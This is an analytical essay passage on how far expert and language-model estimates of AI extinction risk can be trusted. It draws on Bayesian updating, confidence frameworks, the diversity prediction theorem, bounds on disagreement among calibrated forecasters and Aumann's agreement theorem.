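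A commenter on the essay argued that extinction estimates are also hard to use for choosing a policy, because a government needs to know how much the policy would lower the risk. With an asteroid, it can compare the danger if nobody acts with the danger after an attempt at deflection. AI has no clear "nobody acts" case, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A person's single estimate of the chance of AI extinction already includes a guess about how well those efforts and any future regulation will work.

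### How much the argument is meant to prove

People who call the estimates unreliable may mean quite different things. The most radical claim is that the estimates carry no information, because experts would be equally likely to give them whether or not extinction was coming. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would then be 1, so hearing the estimates should change nobody's mind.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defends this reading for a general audience. She calls Hubinger's estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining such hunches only turns many baseless numbers into one. She also writes that experts guess no better than anyone else, and cites the admission by Grace and colleagues that AI researchers do not seem to be accurate forecasters. But that admission includes no comparison with laypeople, and a poor forecaster can still know more than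 a layperson. Her remark that religious predictions of the end have always been wrong proves even less, since anyone alive to check such a prediction would find that it had failed. titotal reaches a similar conclusion, judging the estimates so uncertain that they "are not informative". titotal grants that some evidence goes into them, but thinks it reveals very little about events so far outside past experience.

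A more moderate conclusion is that the numbers carry too little information to justify costly policy. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.01% and treats the experts' answers as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. The estimate rises to 0.05%, which is a real change but may still be far too low to justify a ban on some kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor officially defend this conclusion, though their language often suggests the radical one, as when they write of "made-up numbers" that mostly reflect how much different groups fret about AI. Yet they also think that anyone who gives the estimates some weight should trust forecasting experts over AI experts, because forecasting experts have done better in past research. That advice would make no sense if all the numbers were equally uninformative.

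The mildest conclusion is that single figures mislead, but a fuller account of the uncertainty can be informative. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, defends a version of this view for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, which gives 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two comes from ignorance about the three hidden sides.

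Lohn applies this to a study in which the sceptics gave AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the concerned group gave 25%, a ratio of 250. His scheme, which shows how little we may learn from such a ratio, divides each group's confidence into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The stated probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

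| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

Here both groups find the case for catastrophe equally weak, and disagree only about how much evidence they have against it. Nobody asked the groups for this breakdown, so the figures show only what is mathematically possible. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. He warns that they should be as sceptical of those answers as of the probabilities, since experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Axios makes a similar point about the AI laboratories, where "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

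### Probability and confidence

Narayanan and Kapoor support their view with Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, a 2018 article about national security. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate the probability of a claim from the confidence it deserves. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because the analyst has not studied the race at all. The authors divide confidence into three parts:

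- **Reliability of available evidence** is the degree to which a judgment rests on facts about the case instead of on the analyst's prior.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely the probabilities that a sensible person could defend are spread.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how far the analyst expects the judgment to move if people go on investigating. The less it is likely to move, the more confidence it deserves.

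Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction estimates rest on poor evidence and that opinion about them varies widely. But Friedman and Zeckhauser insist that either problem can occur without the other. Climate scientists run detailed simulations that leave little room for prior assumptions, and still reach substantially different conclusions when they use different models or data. Conversely, an analyst with a very strong prior may see no room for disagreement despite having no evidence about the case. A wide range of opinion is therefore not enough to show that the evidence is poor, so Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate argument about missing reference classes and theories.

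Low confidence doesn't always favour waiting. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar had a military purpose, but they could not find the rest of a weapons programme and reported low confidence that Syria had one. President Bush decided against an attack. The reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more. In 2011 the head of the CIA's bin Laden team was 95% confident that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, while the agency's deputy director put the chance at 60%. President Obama ordered a raid. He had less agreement and weaker evidence than Bush, but his officials had run out of ways to gather more, and each week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to leave.

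Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether professionals use these distinctions. They gave 223 students at the National War College, most of them serving officers, short descriptions of decisions such as a hostage rescue. They varied the probability and each part of confidence separately. All three parts of confidence affected how the students judged the proposals.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out responsiveness, which creates a problem for them. If almost no evidence can change the estimates, as they argue, then governments gain little by waiting for better ones. If evidence can change them, waiting may be wise, but only while the danger remains distant and preventable. People who expect superintelligent AI within a few years will draw different conclusions from the same poor evidence than those who expect it in fifty.

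### The case for keeping the numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that the alternative to a number is usually a vague word. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they think restricting AI development would probably increase it. Both statements involve a judgment of likelihood, and readers cannot tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

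Giving probabilities also limits how far people can consistently revise them later. Suppose a sceptic puts AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic can consistently raise the extinction estimate to at most one in 10,000, because a 1% chance of a one-in-10,000 risk already makes up the original one in a million. A sceptic who jumps to one in a thousand must have misstated one of the earlier estimates. Someone who started at 10% and thought the attack 80% likely could rise to at most 12.5%. Stating these probabilities in advance shows which events would surprise each person, but people with consistent estimates can still all be wrong about extinction.

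The defenders answer the complaint that AI extinction has no reference class by noting that nuclear escalation barely has one. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet governments must still judge whether a given step makes their use more likely. Forecasts can help with other hard questions too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still explaining why it would not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor can easily accept the Ukraine case, because there have been many invasions and threats of invasion and the question resolved within weeks, which makes it similar to the milestone forecasts they already accept. The comparison with nuclear escalation is harder for them to accept, because it suggests that governments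 sometimes have to act on judgments as poorly grounded as AI extinction estimates.

The defenders claim little for any particular figure. They think the main value lies in working out which developments would raise the risk, so that governments can watch for those developments and decide how much risk is unacceptable. Their position is close to Lohn's. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor more about how to use the numbers than about how precise the numbers are.

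### Who has to prove what

Several readers who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is low, or that restrictions would make it worse. One agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. Another, who put the risk at perhaps one in 10,000, imagined reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in twenty years. We would have no reference class and hardly any theory for estimating the danger, this reader argued, but it would be absurd not to prepare. The objection also applies to LeCun's comparison with nuclear war, since Scribner reports that LeCun considers any guess about doom a wild one.

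Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside as beyond the essay's scope. They argue that people who cite high estimates to justify limits on freedom bear the burden of proof. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them for that purpose.

As a rule for decisions this is coherent. A court that acquits for lack of evidence does not find the defendant innocent. But the rule gives no reason to believe that the risk is low, and the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk still needs evidence. The burden of proof also varies by field. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a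 product that its makers are testing on the public will want the makers to carry the burden. Lohn notes that great ignorance can make catastrophe look alarmingly plausible and so encourage more aggressive policy, while Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor returned to the question in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They repeat that the probabilities lack a foundation, and add that nobody can be sure whether a given policy would do good or harm. They expect experts to go on disagreeing because the two camps hold different worldviews that evidence is unlikely to reconcile. They therefore recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong, such as research funding, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

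Their support for open model releases is harder to reconcile with that standard. They concede that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend cautiously encouraging them for now because they worry more about a few companies holding all the power. They must therefore judge uncontrollable superintelligence to be fairly unlikely, or at least less urgent than concentrated corporate power. As one of their readers had argued in reply to the 2024 essay, any choice to prepare for one future at the expense of another reflects a view of how likely each is.

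In May 2026 they set out the burden of proof in more detail in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Most of the essay concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its standard is general. A measure needs stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They accept that precaution can be right. By their standard, voluntary testing of models before release needs little justification and licensing models needs much more, so an estimate too weak to support licensing might still support testing.

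## What spread implies about error

If one person puts the chance of AI extinction at 0.01% and another puts it at 50%, at least one of them is off by at least about 25 percentage points, whatever the right value is. For a group of any size, a little algebra gives the smallest error that a given spread allows. This minimum applies to the individuals' estimates, but their average can still be exactly right.

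### The least error that a spread allows

Call one person's estimate p, the mean of everyone's estimates m, and the right value v. The person's error is p − v, which we can split into the error of the mean and the person's distance from the mean:

p − v = (m − v) + (p − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (m − v)² + (p − m)² + 2(m − v)(p − m). Now average over the whole group. The last term vanishes, because the distances of people above the mean exactly cancel those of people below it. The average of (p − m)² is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. That leaves:

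average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 work on groups of neural networks. Since a square is never negative, the average squared error of the individuals is at least as large as the variance.

Suppose five people answer 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% and 50%. Their mean is 13.1% and their standard deviation is 19 percentage points. The table shows the errors for several possible correct values. The typical individual error is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

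| Right value | Error of the mean (points) | Typical individual error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 13.1 | 23.0 |
| 3% | 10.1 | 21.5 |
| 13.1% | 0 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 36.9 | 41.5 |

Whatever the right value is, the typical error is at least 19 points. But squaring gives large errors a lot of weight, so most people can be closer than that. If the right value is 3%, four of the five people are within 9 points of it, and the person who said 50% misses by 47. The standard deviation of the other four estimates is only 5 points.

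The same algebra works for log-odds. The mean of the five log-odds is −1.75, a probability of 1.7%, and their standard deviation is 1.37. Because 10 to the power 1.37 is about 23, the typical individual error is at least a factor of 23 in odds. If the right value were 1.7%, an error of that size would give an answer of 0.08% or 29%. On this scale, the sceptic's answer of 0.01% affects the result most. Leaving it out lowers the factor to about 8, while leaving out the 50% answer lowers it only to 15.

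Critics are therefore right that individual forecasters' estimates are unreliable. A government that relied on the estimate of one of these five people, picked at random, should expect a large error on either scale.

### Why the mean can still be right or wrong

The mean of the five estimates would be perfect if the right value were 13.1% and badly wrong if it were 80%, and their spread would be the same in both cases. Rearranging the identity shows what the error of the mean depends on:

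squared error of the mean = average squared error of individuals − variance

This version is known as the diversity prediction theorem. The two terms on the right are not independent, so more disagreement does not by itself make a group's average more accurate. Suppose the right value is 3% and the person who said 50% switches to 90%. The standard deviation rises from 19 to 35 points, but that person's error also grows, and the error of the mean rises from 10 to 18 points. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that disagreement does improve accuracy, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Scott Page, after whom the theorem is often named, for arguing this way.

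The formula guarantees only that the squared error of the mean is no greater than the average squared error of the individuals, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses. The mean can still be less accurate than most of the people in the group. If the right value is 3%, the mean of the original five estimates is off by 10.1 points, which is worse than four of the five people. It compares well with the average individual only because one person's estimate was so far out.

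The mean is accurate only if errors in one direction balance errors in the other. Nobody can tell from the estimates alone whether they do, because estimates that are all too high can be just as spread out as estimates whose errors cancel.

### What the right value could be

The algebra works for any v, but it is not obvious what the right probability of a one-off event would be. One candidate is the outcome itself, counted as 1 if humanity goes extinct and 0 if it survives. The squared error is then the Brier score, the penalty used in the earlier scoring-rule example. If humanity survives, the five people's average penalty will be 0.053, with 0.017 from the error of their mean and 0.036 from their variance. If it does not, the average will be 0.79, with 0.036 again from the variance.

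Measured against the outcome, though, even the best possible forecast has an error. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads gets a penalty of 0.25 however it lands, and nobody without foreknowledge could expect to do better. If the chance of an event really is v, the expected penalty for stating p is:

(p − v)² + v(1 − v)

The last part is pure luck, and only (p − v)² reflects a mistake about the chance. A coin toss has such a chance because we can describe its conditions and repeat it. It is less clear whether AI extinction has one, because extinction depends on what companies and governments decide over the coming decades.

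Most people who argue about the number probably mean the probability that the available evidence supports. *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, an essay on rationality, describes the ideal that there is "only one correct probability estimate given the evidence". If that is so, at most one of five people who read the same material and give different estimates can be right. In a 1954 passage quoted in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015), however, the statistician Leonard Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in the same claim.

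Bayes' rule does not settle the matter, because it doesn't specify what probability people should start with. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Rationality of Belief* (2004) that internal consistency, the usual standard of rationality in economics, is too weak to separate rational beliefs from irrational ones. A person could start at one in a trillion for no good reason and remain consistent from then on.

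If Savage is right, the evidence may support a range of values. Suppose a reasonable person could defend anything from 0.4% to 12%. Three of the five people would then make no error, and the other two would miss the range by 0.4 and 38 percentage points. Much of the spread would be legitimate difference of opinion, which weakens the inference from disagreement to error. But a government looking for guidance still wouldn't know whether to plan for 0.4% or 12%, because the evidence would support both equally well.

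People may also disagree because they know different things. *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) studies experts who have different information but share a worldview, so they would agree if they had the same information. For such a group, the natural value to treat as correct is the probability supported by all their information combined. Each expert can reason perfectly and still be far from that value because they lack some of the evidence.

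### How much calibrated people can disagree

To see how far apart people can be without any of them making a mistake, suppose they all start from the same prior p, then see different evidence and update correctly. They will be calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Evidence may raise or lower a person's estimate, but the average estimate, over everything the person might have learned, must equal p. Someone who expected the evidence to raise their estimate on average should have started higher. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) calls this the martingale condition.

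An estimate x lies between 0 and 1, so x² is never larger than x, and the average of x² is at most p, the average of x. The variance of x is the average of x² minus p², so it is at most p − p², or p(1 − p). The estimates in a group are, on average, at least as close in squared distance to their own mean as to p, so the expected variance within the group is also at most p(1 − p).

If the prior is the mean of 16.2% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the ceiling on the standard deviation is 36.8 points, well above the observed 23.0. But this test is far too easy to pass, because no set of answers with that mean, even random ones, could have a standard deviation above 36.8 points. Calibrated people could not reach the ceiling, because they would all have to answer either 0% or 100%, and they would then all be right and so agree.

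Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, found the true ceiling, which is a quarter as large, p(1 − p)/4. The identity helps to show why:

1. Let s be the average variance of a person's estimate around the prior, over all the cases that might arise. It is 0 if nobody has any evidence and p(1 − p) if everyone knows the outcome.
2. Putting p in place of v in the identity splits s into two parts: the variance of the group's mean around the prior, and the expected variance within the group.
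3. Calibrated estimates tend to be higher when the event is really coming, so the group's mean has to move with the truth. The covariance of a calibrated estimate with the outcome equals the variance of the estimate, and it follows that the variance of the mean is at least s²/(p(1 − p)).
4. This leaves at most s − s²/(p(1 − p)) for disagreement within the group. The expression is largest when s is half of p(1 − p), and its value is then p(1 − p)/4.

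Disagreement is greatest when a group's evidence is neither very weak nor very strong, because people with hardly any evidence all stay near the prior and people with excellent evidence all end up near the truth. Arieli and Babichenko show that a group reaches the ceiling on disagreement if half its members know the outcome and the other half know nothing.

For a prior of 16.2%, the true ceiling is a standard deviation of 18.4 points, and the researchers' 23.0 is above it. They disagreed more than calibrated people with that shared prior would on average, but "on average" matters a great deal here. In a group where half the members know the outcome, the spread depends on what the outcome is:

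- If the catastrophe is coming, half the group says 100% and the other half 16.2%, which gives a standard deviation of 41.9 points.
- If it is not coming, half says 0% and the other half 16.2%, which gives 8.1 points.

The ceiling limits the average variance over both cases, weighted by their probabilities, but a survey observes only one case. Under that ceiling, a variance as large as the researchers' could have a probability of up to 64%, so it need not be unusual. The true prior is also unknown. If the researchers had started from a shared prior of about 30%, the ceiling would be 23 points, and they could have moved down to a mean of 16.2% because most of their evidence was reassuring. Arieli and Babichenko also cite Molavi's proof that any single set of answers can be explained by some combination of shared priors and private evidence.

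The survey's spread is therefore at most a hint that the researchers began from different priors or were poorly calibrated. Firm evidence of either would require comparing many sets of forecasts with what happened.

### Limits on the gap between two people

*Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that two calibrated people with a shared prior will seldom disagree radically. If their estimates differ by at least 90 percentage points, one must be at 10% or below and the other at 90% or above, so whatever happens, one of them gave the actual outcome a probability of 10% or less. But when a calibrated person says 10% or less, the event happens in at most 10% of those cases, and when they say 90% or more, it fails to happen in at most 10%. Each person therefore gives the actual outcome such a low probability in at most 10% of all cases, so a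 gap this large can occur in at most 20%.

Burdzy and Pal lowered the limit to 2/11, or about 18%, and showed that it cannot go any lower. An example with eleven equally likely cases reaches this limit. Disaster strikes only in cases 1 and 2. One expert can recognise only case 1, and the other only case 2. In case 1, the first expert says 100%. The second knows only that it is not case 2, and says 10% because one of the ten remaining cases is a disaster. In case 2 they swap roles, and in the other nine cases both say 10%. The experts are therefore 90 points apart in two of the eleven cases, though neither has made a mistake.

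The limit tightens as the gap grows, to about 2% for a gap of 99 points. For gaps of 50 points or less, there is no general limit. If the prior is 50% and one person knows the outcome while the other knows nothing, they are 50 points apart every time. Two people who say 0.01% and 50% could therefore both be calibrated.

How surprising such a pair is depends on the prior, p. Burdzy and Pitman also show that the expected gap between two calibrated people is at most 2p(1 − p), which is 27 percentage points for a prior of 16.2% but only 2 for a prior of 1%. With a 1% prior, two calibrated people would be as far apart as 0.01% and 50% in at most 4% of cases.

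These limits apply to two people chosen in advance. In a large survey, the most extreme answers can come from anyone. *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) shows that the limit rises in proportion to the number of people. With eleven people, a gap of 90 points between the highest and lowest answers could occur every time. The 1,321 researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. Taken literally, calibrated people with a shared prior could not produce that range, because if one of them knows an event is impossible, another cannot be certain it will happen. But if the extreme answers stood for 0.1% and 99.9%, the limit would disappear in any group of 501 or more. The full range of answers in a large survey is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone in it has reasoned badly.

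Calibrated people can still differ by orders of magnitude. If two people start at 1% and one then finds strong evidence that the danger is not real, that person may drop to 0.001% while the other stays at 1%. The thousandfold difference would show only that one of them knew more. But moving someone that far takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, and most of the arguments about AI extinction are public. Private knowledge that strong is hard to imagine on this subject, so it probably explains only a small part of the largest differences.

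### Agreement without accuracy

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, but the everyday word "unreliable" can mean a lack of either. Reliability is how well repeated or parallel measurements agree, and validity is how well they track what they are meant to measure. Five kitchen scales from the same faulty batch may all read a kilogram of flour as 1.2 kilograms, which makes them reliable but not valid. Five scales with unrelated faults may give different readings whose average is close to a kilogram.

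Wide spread among experts' estimates means that reliability between experts is low, and it sets a minimum for their average individual error, as the identity shows. Narrow spread removes that minimum but does not make anyone's estimate more accurate. A recent study of AI systems is a good test of how well agreement indicates accuracy.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.0. Newer models agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among those released since 5 March 2026, compared with 5.5 among those released earlier.

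Using the means and standard deviations of both groups, the identity gives their typical errors for various right values.

| Right value | Typical error of a language model (points) | Typical error of a researcher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.1 | 28.1 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 23.8 |
| 30% | 20.3 | 26.8 |
| 70% | 60.0 | 58.5 |

The typical model is more accurate than the typical researcher if the right value is below about 55%, mainly because few of the models gave very high answers. Unless the right value is close to 10%, nearly all of a model's error is the error of the models' mean, so nearly all the models are wrong together and averaging their answers will not help.

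Kauk also measured reliability in the technical sense, by asking each model the same question five times. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and their settings rather than chance differences between runs, was 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five. A single answer was only moderately reliable because the models gave such similar numbers that chance accounted for much of the variation. These figures measure how consistently a model answers, not whether its answer is correct.

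Shared training data could explain why the models' answers agree, even if those answers reflect no insight into the risk. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, including surveys of experts and discussions of those surveys. Of the short explanations the models gave for their answers, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk thinks the 10% figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human forecasters to cluster around published figures in the same way.

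Language models agree closely on other questions too, including ones they get wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of that correlation comes from how error is measured. Forecasts of an event that happens can only be too low or exact, so even two people guessing independently would have correlated errors. But the three models also all tended to overestimate how often things happen, and their Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 were about twice the human crowd's 0.084 (lower is better). The crowd had the advantage of more forecasters and could follow the news, but the result still shows that models can agree closely without being especially accurate.

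A cleaner test uses only the questions that two models both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. So the growing agreement Kauk found among newer models could have come with greater ability and still reflect a shared error.

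Aitchison and colleagues found the same closeness in more recent models when they looked for the best team of forecasters on 113 questions from 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that the best team did almost as well without one of them. It did worst without Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy but whose forecasts differed more from the others'. Treating each forecaster as independent evidence can therefore greatly exaggerate how much evidence there is. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have a correlation of 0.5 and are equally large on average, the mean of 241 forecasts is no more accurate than the mean of two independent ones.

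Some of Kauk's results fit the more favourable reading that the models' estimates reflect some information about the risk. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models also gave wider uncertainty ranges, whereas models simply repeating a number with growing confidence would be expected to give narrower ones. But more capable models may also have memorised more of what experts have published. Kauk suggests training models on data without the published estimates and then asking them again. If they still gave about 10%, copied survey results could no longer explain the agreement, though the models would still share most of their other training text.

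## What it means that discussion did not bring agreement

The argument from disagreement assumes that estimates which track evidence would move much closer together once people had exchanged their reasons. The mathematician Robert Aumann gave this assumption some support in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), where he proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people who know each other's estimates cannot go on holding different ones. Estimates in the 2022 tournament hardly moved closer together, but how much this counts against them depends on whether the forecasters met those conditions.

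### How stating numbers can lead to agreement

Aumann considered two people who start from the same prior, follow Bayes' rule and have different private information. If their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that this works because another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If an equally rational person gives a much lower estimate than yours, they have probably seen something reassuring that you haven't, and you should lower yours.

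Aumann's theorem describes the agreement such people reach, and *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how they could reach it. The two people take turns stating their current probability, and each revises it after hearing the other's. As long as each has only a finite number of possible pieces of information, they arrive at the same probability after a finite number of turns.

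Suppose a machine prints a ticket with a number from 1 to 9, all equally likely, and Ann and Ben want to know the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is from 1 to 3, from 4 to 6, or from 7 to 9. Ben learns only whether it is from 1 to 4, from 5 to 8, or 9. Both know what kind of information the other gets. The number is 1.

1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3.
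2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Ann's answer rules out 7, 8 and 9, but he had already ruled them out, so he says 1/2.
3. Ben would have said 0 if the number were 5 or 6. His answer therefore tells Ann that it is at most 4, which she already knew, and she says 1/3 again.
4. If the number were 4, Ann would have worked that out from Ben's answer and said 100%. Because she didn't, Ben rules out 4 and says 1/3.

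Anyone who stopped listening after the third step would have heard Ann and Ben disagree by 17 percentage points and Ann refuse to change her estimate. Ben changes his mind only when he works out why she refused, and he then adopts her number rather than one halfway between theirs.

A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* stresses the difference between learning from someone's estimate and compromising with it. In one of its examples, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. The coin is flipped twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both put the chance that the coin favours heads at 90%. When Benjamin hears Abigail's estimate, he realises that she saw heads too, possibly on the other flip, and raises his own estimate to 94%. If they had simply compromised,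 both would have stayed at 90%.

Numbers alone can also leave out useful information. If two people each roll a fair die in secret, both will put the chance that the rolls match at 1/6, whatever they rolled. They agree at once but learn nothing from exchanging estimates, although telling each other their rolls would settle the question. Forecasters who want to learn from one another therefore need to share reasons as well as estimates, as participants in the tournament did.

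### What a failure to agree can show

When people keep disagreeing although everyone's estimate is common knowledge, at least one of Aumann's other assumptions must be false. The theorem gives no way to tell which one. Several could plausibly fail for forecasters of AI extinction:

- They may have different priors. One person may start from how rarely a new technology has killed large numbers of people, and another from what happened to other species when humans became more capable than them.
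- Some of them may not follow Bayes' rule. They may ignore awkward evidence or defend a number because they have already stated it in public.
- They may doubt one another's rationality. An AI expert who thinks that superforecasters don't understand the technology has little reason to treat their low estimates as a summary of evidence.
- The estimates may not be common knowledge. Tournament participants could look up other people's numbers, but nobody could be sure who had read what, and about half of the experts left early.

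Only failing to follow Bayes' rule is clearly a fault in reasoning. Cowen and Hanson suspect that people often disagree because each starts out believing they reason better than others. They call many such disagreements dishonest, because the same people would criticise that attitude in someone else.

Even the conclusion that some assumption failed requires a finished conversation. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that almost any finite series of estimates could be the start of a conversation between two rational people with a common prior. One person could say 0.4% and the other 3% a hundred times before they suddenly agreed. The proof works backwards from the final estimate. Each step adds imaginary situations in which the speaker would have given the same number whatever they knew, so the number reveals nothing. The listener's reply then rules those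 situations out.

The proof also covers a conversation in which one person knows everything relevant and never changes their estimate, while the other's estimate keeps changing until it matches. A forecaster whose estimate stays the same could therefore be stubborn or better informed, and the estimates alone wouldn't show which.

This is a weak defence of the tournament's forecasters, though. It requires private information that fits the particular conversation exactly, and most arguments about AI extinction are public. It is much more likely that the forecasters still disagreed because they had different priors or doubted the other side.

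Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could not explain one pattern of disagreement as rational. If one person says 0% or 100%, the other has to agree immediately, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof. At every stage of the tournament, at least one superforecaster gave a 0% chance of AI extinction by 2030 while others gave a higher one, which breaks this rule only if the zeros are taken literally.

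### The same evidence from different starting points

Different priors alone can keep people in disagreement, even if they all reason consistently. Under Bayes' rule, people who interpret a piece of evidence in the same way multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. The table shows how shared evidence of different strengths would change the tournament's final median estimates of AI extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

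| Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Starting from 0.38% | Starting from 3% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 23.6% | 19.9 |
| 100 | 27.6% | 75.6% | 48.0 |
| 1,000 | 79.2% | 96.9% | 17.6 |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 99.7% | 2.2 |

In every row, the odds on the right are about 8 times those on the left. But evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 widens the gap between the two percentages from under 3 points to about 20, even though both people interpret it identically. After a year of alarming news, the two camps could therefore be further apart in percentage points than ever, even if neither had become more stubborn. Only very strong evidence would bring their percentages back together.

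The constant ratio also weakens the argument from disagreement. The gap in odds between two such people depends only on where they started, so we can't tell from it how much evidence they have taken in since. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that different priors explain much of the spread. But someone at 3% could have started at 0.01% and seen a lot of worrying evidence, or started at 50% and seen a lot of reassuring evidence. A persistent eightfold gap is consistent with either history, and also with neither person having seen any evidence.

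People may also interpret the same event in opposite ways. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. In explaining their forecasts of much larger catastrophes, some panellists said they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

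Suppose such an accident happens. An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 3% might consider the accident three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not, because it shows that companies cannot control their systems. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% might consider it half as likely, because early accidents lead to regulation. The expert's estimate rises to 8.5% and the superforecaster's falls to 0.19%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, yet an accident that might have settled their disagreement has increased the ratio between their odds from 8 to 49.

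### When evidence makes opinions merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found conditions under which people with different priors come to agree. Miller and Sanchirico's *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996) explains the result using two people who watch a sequence of events and update their opinions after each one. If they agree at the start about which events are possible, their opinions about the rest of the sequence will converge. The theorem assumes that both people watch the same stream of data indefinitely, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* makes clear.

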